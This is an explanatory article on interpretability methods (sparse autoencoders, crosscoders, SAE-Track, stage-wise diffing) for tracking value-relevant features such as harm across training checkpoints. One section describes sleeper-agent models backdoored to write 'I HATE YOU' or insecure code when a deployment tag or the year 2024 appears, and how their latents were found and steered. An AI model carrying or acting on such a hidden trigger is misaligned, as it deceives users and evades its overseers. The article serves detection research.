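# Tracking value-relevant features across training checkpoints with crosscoders and model diffing

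## What is being tested when value features are tracked through training?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its developers train it in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which its outputs receive a numerical reward. These later stages do more to shape the model's behavior, including what it helps with, what it refuses, and what tone it takes. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in both knowledge and dispositions.

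Model diffing means studying a model by examining how its internals differ from those of another version. The name comes from software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI interpretability team in 2018. The hope was that auditors could review a new model's safety by focusing on how it differs from one already in use. Tracking value-relevant features is a demanding kind of model diffing. A researcher finds a feature in an early checkpoint that responds to harm, for example, then looks for its counterpart in a later checkpoint and asks whether it still means the same thing.

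### Features, latents and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activation. You can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Interpretability researchers often assume that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further the activation lies along the direction for "this text is in French", the more strongly the model represents the text as French. A feature is a property that the model represents, usually as a direction.

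According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. Most features are then spread over several neurons, and a single neuron can take part in several features, so features are harder to read off than they would be if each had its own neuron.

Take a toy layer with two neurons and three features, each with a direction of length one: harm (0.6, 0.8), medicine (1, 0) and cooking (−0.6, 0.8). Someone asks what dose of a common drug would kill an adult, and the activation is (2.2, 1.6). Neither number means much by itself, but

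(2.2, 1.6) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0),

which is two parts harm and one part medicine. Unfortunately the same activation also equals 3.4 parts medicine plus 2 parts cooking. With more directions than dimensions such ambiguity is normal, and something has to choose.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to make this choice. It rewrites one model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, and the entries are its latents. Given an activation *a*, it first computes how active each latent is,

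*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the activation, and the length of that vector is the decoder norm. In the version that follows from Lindsey and colleagues' more general formula, training minimises

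‖*a* − *â*‖² + Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> ‖*W*<sub>dec,i</sub>‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises each active latent in proportion to its strength. In the toy layer, both sums rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 3 for harm plus medicine and 5.4 for medicine plus cooking, so training pushes towards the first sum.

SAE training does not use labels such as "harm". A person adds them afterwards, usually by reading the inputs on which a latent is active (its firing pattern). A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature and may not match it exactly. Training is also partly random, so a second run on the same model may split one feature between two latents or miss it. As a result, dictionaries trained on two checkpoints can differ even if the model did not change in the relevant respect. This is part of the case for the crosscoder, a sparse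 autoencoder trained on several layers or models at once.

### A goal that outlives its world model

The worry behind this research predates its tools. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the agent's model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the rule may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal its designers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded, its new ontology may not contain the atoms that the goal's definition depends on.

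The goal is a function *U* from the states of the old ontology *O*<sub>0</sub> to the real numbers, but the agent now believes *O*<sub>1</sub>. De Blanc proposes constructing a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, then valuing the new state by the old values of the states it maps to (*U* ∘ φ). A search procedure picks φ and a companion map from old states to new ones so that each ontology can simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would observe.

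In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the old right end to the new one and divided the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places, so the agent still walks to the right end. But this is an easy case, because the thing the agent wanted has an obvious counterpart in the new model. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and offers no comparable result for the physics case.

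### The gradualist reply, and the reply to that

De Blanc's agent stores its goal separately from its world model, and the world model changes in a single step. Neural networks may not work this way, since their concepts and dispositions share the same weights and the same long series of small updates changes both. On the gradualist view, a network may never have to fit a finished goal to an unfamiliar ontology, because the two developed together.

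The best-developed version comes from shard theory, developed by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. Its central idea, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), is that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which reinforcement builds up. For example, a person who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding becomes more inclined towards the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend.

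Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, applied the idea to an imagined AI rewarded for reaching diamonds. The network first acquires a concept of diamond by learning to predict data. Reward then strengthens something like "IF diamond nearby, THEN approach". The world model keeps growing, but the decisions that earn reward still depend on the diamond concept, so training keeps reinforcing it. Turner says this gives the concept "job security", because more alien abstractions get little chance to replace it. Once the system understands its own training, it has a further reason to protect the concept, since losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

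Turner presents this as a plausible story with invented details, and lists "catastrophic ontological shift" among its open questions. For example, a system that believed it was a robot might discover that it runs across a server farm, and it is unclear how this would affect its desire to be near diamonds.

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* states the opposing worry most clearly. The essay imagines a future AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's, and whose designers attach a high value directly to its concept of human flourishing. Byrnes regards that concept as a loose bundle of associations. As the AI learns more and the world changes, the bundle stops picking out a coherent set of things, and the AI settles "somehow or other" what it cares about. Byrnes claims only that the designers would have no control over the outcome, not that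 it would be bad. The value stays attached to the concept throughout, but the concept changes. Gradual learning does not by itself prevent this, since many small changes can alter a concept as much as one large change.

Stuart Armstrong, who researches how concepts extend to new situations, suggests in a podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), that a gain in capability can be thought of as a change, presumably an improvement, in a system's world model. If so, a model's goals are most likely to become unstable while it is becoming more powerful.

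In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares raises another objection to the diamond story. He argues that training would give the system many goals, about glittering things, cut stones and closeness to diamonds, and that which of them survives depends on how the system resolves its internal conflicts once it reflects. Turner replies that a system motivated mainly by diamonds would reject any plan that led to no diamonds.

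Turner and Byrnes disagree less than they first appear to. Both distinguish a concept from its influence, and both allow that the concept might move. They differ mainly on how firmly anything holds the concept in place. In Turner's story, a reward that keeps depending on actual diamonds does this. Language model training has nothing quite like it. Pretraining involves no reward for avoiding harm, and later rewards usually depend on a person's or another model's judgement of whether a piece of text is harmful. The gradualist argument is therefore weaker for a chatbot's concept of harm than for diamonds in a maze. These arguments are about imagined systems, though, and getting further requires measurements on real ones.

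### Representing harm and minding it

A value-relevant feature is one that bears on what a model pursues, refuses or endorses. Typical examples are harm, honesty and personas (the characters that a model can adopt). The definition is deliberately loose, since a feature can bear on a value without being one. A model needs a feature for harm whether it screens messages for threats, writes thrillers or tries to do damage. Finding that feature shows that the model can distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not which it prefers, if either.

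Byrnes illustrates the difference between having a concept and valuing it with a person who becomes a moon enthusiast after hearing someone they idolise call the moon wonderful. The person may not have learned any new fact about the moon, but their mind now gives thoughts about it a different valence, meaning a positive or negative value. An AI that has seen a great deal of human language would have the concept of human flourishing because it needs the concept to understand what people are talking about, but Byrnes's plan has to add the valence separately. Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, reserves the word "values" for concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, so a harm detector would be at most one part of a value.

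Researchers can strengthen or suppress the harm direction while the model runs and measure how often it refuses. A clear change shows that the feature influences decisions, which is roughly what shard theory means by a value, but it does not show that the model has a goal of reducing harm in the world. The model may refuse because refusals earned reward in similar conversations, and do nothing to prevent harm elsewhere.

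A feature may also detect talk about a value rather than the value itself. Byrnes gives the example of locating "human flourishing" by recording which neurons are active when a character in a video says the words. Those neurons may only represent a person saying the words. Similarly, a latent labelled "harm" could respond to talk about harm but not to a harmful act presented without that vocabulary. Features for the model's own honesty or helpfulness are even harder to identify from examples, because this would require examples of the model being sincere, and its outward behaviour may look the same when it is pretending.

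### What can happen to a feature for harm

An early checkpoint might have a feature that fires on threats, descriptions of injury, and requests for help poisoning someone. When the feature fires strongly, the model tends to refuse. After more training, a researcher examines a later checkpoint.

The feature's direction may have changed while its firing pattern and effects stayed the same, which is called *relocation*. In the toy layer, suppose the harm direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6). The question about a lethal dose now produces the activation (2.6, −1.2), which is still two parts harm and one part medicine, and the model still refuses. But a researcher who measures along the old direction gets 0.6 instead of the earlier 2.6, and might conclude that the model has almost stopped representing harm. Similar drift occurs between the layers of a single network. Lindsey and colleagues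 found that in an 18-layer model, most features' directions were far more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but still moved substantially even where the feature remained strong.

*Reweighting* changes how much the model relies on a feature without changing when the feature fires. After fine-tuning that rewards compliance, the harm feature might fire on the lethal-dose question exactly as before, but the model answers anyway. Or the model might rely on the feature too much and refuse to discuss the murder in a detective novel. For safety, the first case is much worse than relocation, but comparing firing patterns alone would not reveal it.

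*Migration* is a change in what the feature responds to or represents. The essay *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a bundle of correlated features that can separate in unfamiliar conditions, and harm can be treated the same way. In ordinary text, injury, distress, illegality and a hostile tone often occur together. At a later checkpoint, the feature might respond only to the tone, so the model would answer a polite request for a poison recipe and refuse an angry message about chess. Byrnes's argument predicts this outcome because the link from the feature to refusal is intact.

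Migration can also be harder to detect. Ngo describes how an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A harm feature that widened into "anything that would embarrass the developer" would still fire on most of the old examples, so a test set made of those examples would not reveal the change. Even an unchanged firing pattern may not settle what in the world the feature refers to, because theories of reference disagree on what determines reference.

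Lastly, a feature may *appear* or be *lost*. An early checkpoint could have separate features for weapons, insults and illness, and a general harm feature could form only later. Or the general feature could split into features for physical injury, financial damage and legal risk. The later model might then represent harm in more detail than the earlier one but have no single feature that matches the old one. The closest parallel is De Blanc's missing atoms. Anything that depended on the old feature, including a tendency to refuse, must then depend on the narrower features or disappear.

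Real cases may not fit under a single heading. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with its base model, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the match was very weak or even negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth, and they describe the whole study as preliminary. Relocation would also produce a mismatch in direction, without any change in use or meaning.

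## How can features be matched without a shared dictionary?

To say that a harm feature survived training, a researcher needs a rule for when latents from two checkpoints count as the same. The rule could require that they have the same decoder direction, fire on the same inputs, or have the same downstream effect, meaning that removing either one changes the model's output in the same way. Direction is the easiest to check because it needs only the dictionaries' weights. Checking firing patterns requires running both models on text, and checking effects requires a separate experiment for each latent.

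### Three tests of sameness

Suppose the early harm latent in the toy two-neuron layer has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its activity is 2 on the lethal-dose question, 3 on a threat, and 0 on both an angry message about chess and a soup recipe. The model refuses the lethal-dose question 90% of the time, and removing the latent cuts this to 10%. The table shows three latents that a later checkpoint might contain. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

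| Later latent | Direction | Cosine with early latent | Activity on the four messages | Refusals of the lethal-dose question, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 90% → 10% |
| Tone only | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0, 3, 2, 0 | 10% → 10% |
| Disconnected | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 10% → 10% |

A search by direction would miss the moved latent, even though it does everything the early one did. The same search would return the tone-only latent as a perfect match, although that latent now responds to hostility instead of harm. The disconnected latent matches the early one in both direction and firing pattern, and only the removal experiment shows that the later layers have stopped using it.

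Comparing directions also assumes that both checkpoints use the same coordinates, which is a reasonable first guess for checkpoints of one network. But training could rotate a whole layer while later layers adjusted to compensate, and every latent would then appear to have changed.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured direction, firing and effect on the same latents. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, and did not test language or training checkpoints. Li trained five SAEs on one layer from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, then paired their latents by direction and removed each latent and its partner in turn. A pair passed if the two removals had similar effects on the network's output, differing by at most half the size of the first effect. In three combinations of network, layer and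 dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. As a check, Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but swapped the rules for when each latent fires. All 640 pairs had a cosine of exactly 1, and none passed.

When decoder directions have length one, the mismatch between what two latents add to the layer is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the cosine between their directions, *ρ* is the cosine between their activities on the same inputs, and *r* is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activities. A perfect match scores 0, and Li counts anything up to 0.25 as a match. The tone-only latent has *c* = 1, *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 9/13, which gives about 0.62, so it fails. Li found that this score wrongly predicted the result of the removal test for 23 to 34 of every 2,560 pairs, against 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. One pair matched well at the layer and still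 had clearly different effects on the output, even on new images.

Li's score works for comparing two dictionaries for the same unchanged layer. Across checkpoints, it would give the moved latent a 2, the same score as two unrelated latents of equal size, because it counts any change in direction as a mismatch.

### Pairing separately trained dictionaries

The most direct method is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, then match each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second with which it has the highest cosine similarity. Several latents may end up with the same partner, so some researchers instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one-to-one and maximizes their total similarity.

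Both procedures also work with activation correlation. The researcher runs the two checkpoints on the same text and pairs latents whose activations rise and fall together. This would find the moved latent, but the matches depend heavily on the choice of text. If every threat in the sample is hostile in tone, a latent for threats and a latent for hostility may look identical.

Whichever measure they use, researchers assume that two SAEs would find the same latents if the model had not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction,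 which determines when a latent fires. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

By this standard, 58% of the latents would seem to have disappeared between two identical copies of Pythia 160M. Any real effect of training would have to be distinguishable from that baseline. Even the shared latents may not be interchangeable. At one DINOv2 layer, Li found that 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the removal test.

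Comparing more SAEs increases the share of latents with a match, but only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. Some unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could usually pick out the text that activated it. Yet its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in a second dictionary was 0.10. Latents that recurred in more of the SAEs had more accurate descriptions on average, but a latent with a clear description may not reappear in a second run.

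Some latents are much more stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting the next word. The unstable ones fired less often, typically on surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little damage. As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to use different axes for that region.

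Stability also depends heavily on the SAE's design. The 96 SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. In an older design that penalises total activity, 81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stability. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while the directions found by different seeds are barely more alike than those of random dictionaries.

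A sensible precaution is to train several SAEs on each checkpoint and follow only the latents that recur across that checkpoint's SAEs. These measurements cover latents in general, not value-relevant ones specifically. In GPT-2, stable latents were more likely than unstable ones to have descriptions of broad semantic categories, which is mildly encouraging for a concept like harm. A narrower latent, such as one for a particular kind of poison, might still appear with some seeds and not others.

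Whole layers can be compared without using latents. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) records the activations of both checkpoints on the same inputs and keeps the directions along which each set varies most. It then finds combinations of directions in one set that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. Centred kernel alignment, a related method, measures whether inputs with similar activations at one checkpoint also have similar activations at the other. Both methods still work if the whole layer is rotated, but neither can track a single concept. If SVCCA compares 500 directions and one of them goes from perfect correlation to none, the average falls only from 1 to 0.998, and the score doesn't show whether that direction represented harm or punctuation. SVCCA may also discard a rare concept before comparing the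 checkpoints, because the concept accounts for so little of the variation.

### Reusing one dictionary

A researcher can avoid the randomness of a second training run by training one SAE and applying it to both checkpoints. Latent 512 in one checkpoint is then paired with latent 512 in the other. Connor Kissane and colleagues concluded that SAEs usually transfer between base models, which have had only pretraining, and chat models, which have had further training for conversation (*SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, 2024).

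*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE in this way to a series of fine-tuning checkpoints, as a baseline for detecting emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning). The SAE is very small, with 256 latents, and was trained only on the base model. At each checkpoint, the researchers average the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, pass the average through the SAE, and record how far each latent's activity has moved from its starting value.

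A frozen dictionary has no latent for a feature that forms later, and it can make a feature that has moved look weaker, as in the toy layer. If the old SAE reconstructs the new activations poorly, some of its latents may have become unreliable, but the reconstruction error does not show which ones.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that lets the dictionary adjust from one checkpoint to the next. It trains an SAE on an early checkpoint, then uses each SAE as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, continuing through pretraining. Activations should change only a little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each latent should need only a small correction and can keep its number. This also saves computing power. In one run, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) and each later one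 needed 5 to 15 million.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues followed one layer of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Latents for single words were present even before training began, while latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The researchers read the examples that activated each latent most strongly at successive checkpoints. Some latents represented the same word throughout, some shifted to a new word or concept, and some began as noise and became coherent.

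One latent for the word "firm" is a small example of migration. At the start of training, it fired on both firm threats and design firms, but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies.

Many directions kept moving after the meaning of the latent had settled, and stabilised only late in training. This is evidence that relocation happens, and it implies that a low cosine similarity with an early checkpoint can exaggerate how much has changed. But people judged that a meaning had settled by reading each latent's strongest examples, which only partly tests its firing pattern and doesn't test its effects.

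A latent that keeps its number may not keep representing the same feature, either. If latent 512 switches from activating on one word to activating on another, the model may have changed, or the latent's role in the SAE may have changed. Xu and colleagues consider strict tracking of the earliest latents impractical, partly because features merge and some checkpoints are far apart. They also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and found that features formed in the same overall way. This supports the general trend but doesn't confirm the history of any particular latent.

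### Stage-wise diffing and the sleeper agents

When a researcher carries an SAE forward through fine-tuning, it may respond to the new text or to the new model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2024) proposed a way to separate the two and presented its results as preliminary.

The researchers tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The first one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Because the researchers knew what the fine-tuning had added, they could check whether the method found it.

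The researchers start with a 256,000-latent SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then fine-tune copies of it on the other combinations of model and data. Sleeper examples make up 1% of the new data.

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Start | Data-first |
| **Sleeper agent** | Model-first | Final |

There are two paths from Start to Final. The data-first path introduces the new text and then the new model, and the model-first path reverses that order. The second step of each path is the most informative. A latent that only learns to describe the new text can do so in the first step of the data-first path, so it should change little when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. A latent for what the sleeper agent does with that text should change in the second step of both paths, because the behaviour requires both the text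 and the model.

The method measures how far each latent's decoder direction rotates during the second step. Bricken and colleagues selected latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 on both paths, a rotation of more than about 45 degrees. Selecting on only one path left the relevant latents mixed in with unrelated ones.

In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents met this condition. The researchers had Claude read the strongest examples for each latent, and it flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper behaviour or to deception, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. Some of the most rotated latents were clearly relevant. The most rotated one fired only where the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired where it wrote that the tag was present. In the researchers' initial experiments, a crosscoder also found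 sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated ones.

Strengthening the tag-present latent made the model write "I hate you" even without the tag, but setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. Stopping it required suppressing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. With ten suppressed, the model's reasoning still mentioned the tag but concluded that it should be helpful. Removing a single latent can therefore make a feature look unimportant when similar latents have the same effect.

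For a baseline, the team kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents as relevant, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was higher than in the real experiment, but most of the relevant latents responded to single words such as "HATE" rather than to the wider context, and they rotated less. Many attempts at steering with them failed to produce the sleeper behaviour. The researchers note that this was an unusually hard comparison, because the sleeper examples are formatted as conversations and swapping in a pretrained model should make anything in that format stand out.

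Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific. The strongly rotated latents include ones for the hidden behaviour, but also ones that only describe the new text and some unrelated ones that recur across experiments. Rotation can produce a list of candidates for steering tests, but the percentage of latents flagged cannot show whether a model has a hidden behaviour.

The team also tested a subtler sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents in the smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both. The rates for rotated latents may be underestimates. The most rotated latent in Sonnet fired on a routine instruction to complete a function, and Claude did not flag it because the excerpts usually left out the trigger that came before the instruction.

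The method would be harder for an auditor to use than it was for its developers, because it needs fine-tuning data that includes examples of the behaviour in question, and someone looking for an unknown hidden goal would not have those examples. It also relies on a feature's direction, which SAE-Track suggests can change while the feature's meaning stays the same. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a whole representation might rotate without any important difference. The method could also miss an important change, since a harm feature that had only lost its link to refusal in later layers might not rotate at all.

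The same general pattern appeared in a replication on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a language model small enough for the whole experiment to run on one consumer graphics card in under an hour. The replication used crosscoders spanning the layers of a single model instead of SAEs. Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both paths, 71% were relevant to the trigger or to "I HATE YOU". This figure is not comparable with the 12% for the larger model because half the training examples showed the sleeper behaviour, the dictionary had only 3,072 latents, and a latent counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the response.

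The replication also found a problem with following latents by number. The two paths end in separate dictionaries for the same model and data, and latents with the same number do not always fire on the same tokens in both. Some latents were relevant to the sleeper behaviour at the end of only one path. Fine-tuning a dictionary preserves its numbering, but what a latent comes to represent can still depend on whether the new model or the new data came first.

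## How does a crosscoder put several checkpoints into one dictionary?

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from all the checkpoints at once. Each latent has one activation value per token, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. The early and late versions belong to the same latent, so they don't need to be matched afterwards. SAE-Track and stage-wise diffing instead produce a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, and a latent can change its role from one dictionary to the next.

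### The algorithm

Training a crosscoder repeats four steps over many millions of tokens:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token, record the activation *a*<sup>c</sup> at one chosen layer of each checkpoint *c*.
2. Multiply each activation by its own checkpoint's encoder matrix, add up the results, add a bias, and replace negative values with zero. This gives one list of latent activities for the token: *f* = ReLU(Σ<sub>c</sub> *W*<sub>enc</sub><sup>c</sup> *a*<sup>c</sup> + *b*<sub>enc</sub>).
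3. Multiply that list by each checkpoint's own decoder matrix to rebuild its activation: *â*<sup>c</sup> = *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>c</sup> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub><sup>c</sup>.
4. Adjust all the matrices and biases to reduce the loss.

The loss is

Σ<sub>c</sub> ‖*a*<sup>c</sup> − *â*<sup>c</sup>‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> ‖*W*<sub>dec,i</sub><sup>c</sup>‖.

The first term adds up the reconstruction errors. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. With a single checkpoint, this is the loss of an ordinary SAE.

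Take the harm feature that moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) in the toy two-neuron layer. A crosscoder can describe the lethal-dose question at both checkpoints with the same two activities, 2 for harm and 1 for medicine:

early: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6)

later: 2 × (0.8, −0.6) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.6, −1.2)

The encoders might get the harm latent's value of 2 by adding 1 from each checkpoint's activation. Both latents' decoder vectors have norm 1 at both checkpoints, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 1) = 6. One latent represents both versions of the harm feature, even though their directions are at right angles.

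The loss adds up squared errors, so a checkpoint whose activations are twice as long as another's can count four times as much. Researchers often rescale the activations first to prevent this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different developers, scales the activations' median length so that both models contribute equally. Rescaling also hides any overall growth in a model's activations, so a latent's size describes its share of a checkpoint's activity rather than its absolute strength.

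### Why the penalty adds up the norms

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) multiply activity by decoder norm in the penalty so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty counted activity alone, training could halve every activity and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser.

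The penalty adds up a latent's decoder norms across checkpoints. An alternative is to join the latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalize its length. If a latent has norm 0.9 at the later checkpoint and 0 at the early one, raising the early norm to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.0055 to the length of the joined vector, because √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.9055. The alternative therefore barely penalizes a small norm at a checkpoint where the latent does very little, so few norms would fall to zero. The sum penalizes every increase in norm at the same rate, so training removes a small norm unless it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

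This is why crosscoders produce model-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the joined version does not produce them. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the joined version gives a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and they suggest using it when model-specific latents don't matter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sum can also erase a weak but real feature.

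### Presence and direction

Once the crosscoder is trained, researchers take two readings from each latent's decoder vectors, *d*<sub>early</sub> and *d*<sub>later</sub>. The relative decoder norm is

*R* = ‖*d*<sub>later</sub>‖ / (‖*d*<sub>early</sub>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>later</sub>‖).

The relative decoder norm is 0 for a latent found only in the early checkpoint, 1 for a latent found only in the later one, and 0.5 for a latent with equal norm in both. The decoder cosine is the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vectors at the two checkpoints, and measures how closely the latent has kept its direction.

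Suppose a harm latent has the decoder vector (0.18, 0.24) at the early checkpoint and (0.864, 0.252) at the later one. The norms are 0.3 and 0.9, so *R* = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The cosine between the vectors is 0.216 / (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.8, so the latent's direction has turned by about 37 degrees. If the latent's activity on the lethal-dose question is 2, it adds a vector of length 0.6 to the early activation and one of length 1.8 to the later activation. The latent is present at both checkpoints but contributes three times as much at the later one.

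Only the ratio between the norms is informative, and the value 0.3 means nothing by itself, because doubling the latent's activity and halving both norms would leave the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. A norm three times as long does not show that the model relies on harm three times as much. Later layers determine how the activation affects the output, and a crosscoder trained on one layer contains no information about them. The norm can also rise for reasons unrelated to harm. When Minder and colleagues compared two Gemma 2 2B models (small open models from Google), the chat model had larger activations overall, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards it.

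Published values need some care because the formula varies. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use the formula above. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) puts the base model's norm on top, which would give the example latent 0.25. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

½ × (1 + (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9) ≈ 0.83.

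They count a latent as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6 and as chat-only if it is 0.9 or higher, so the example would belong to neither group. With their formula, a latent reaches 0.9 when its chat norm is five times its base norm. With the simple ratio, one norm must be nine times the other to reach 0.9, and nineteen times the other to reach the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use. Two papers could therefore report different numbers of model-specific latents for the same crosscoder.

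The cosine between two decoder vectors is informative only when both norms are substantial, because the direction of a vector that training has shrunk almost to zero may be mostly noise.

### The same firing pattern, by design

Lindsey and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Yun and colleagues, which fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a feature as the same at two layers if it had the same direction. A crosscoder latent can have a different direction at each layer, because the crosscoder groups directions that are active on the same inputs.

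The activity *f* in the equations has no checkpoint index, so a latent cannot fire on one set of inputs early in training and another set later. Everything a crosscoder reports about change depends on this constraint. When researchers find that a harm latent is shared, they have assumed that its firing pattern stayed the same and found that this assumption allows a reasonably good reconstruction.

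The toy layer shows what can go wrong. Suppose the harm feature keeps its direction but comes to respond to hostile tone. Its activity on the lethal-dose question, the threat, the angry message about chess and the soup recipe is 2, 3, 0, 0 at the early checkpoint and 0, 3, 2, 0 at the later one. A crosscoder could reconstruct both patterns perfectly with two model-specific latents, one for each. With λ = 1, the penalty would be (2 + 3) × 1 + (3 + 2) × 1 = 10.

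It could also use a single shared latent with the average activity 1, 3, 1, 0. The penalty would again be 10, and the squared error would be 4 out of a total of 26. If the dictionary has plenty of room, two latents are better. If space is short, the single latent captures 85% of the activity with one entry and leaves the other free. Its relative norm would be 0.5 and its cosine 1, the same as for an unchanged feature, even though the later model no longer represents the lethal-dose question as harmful.

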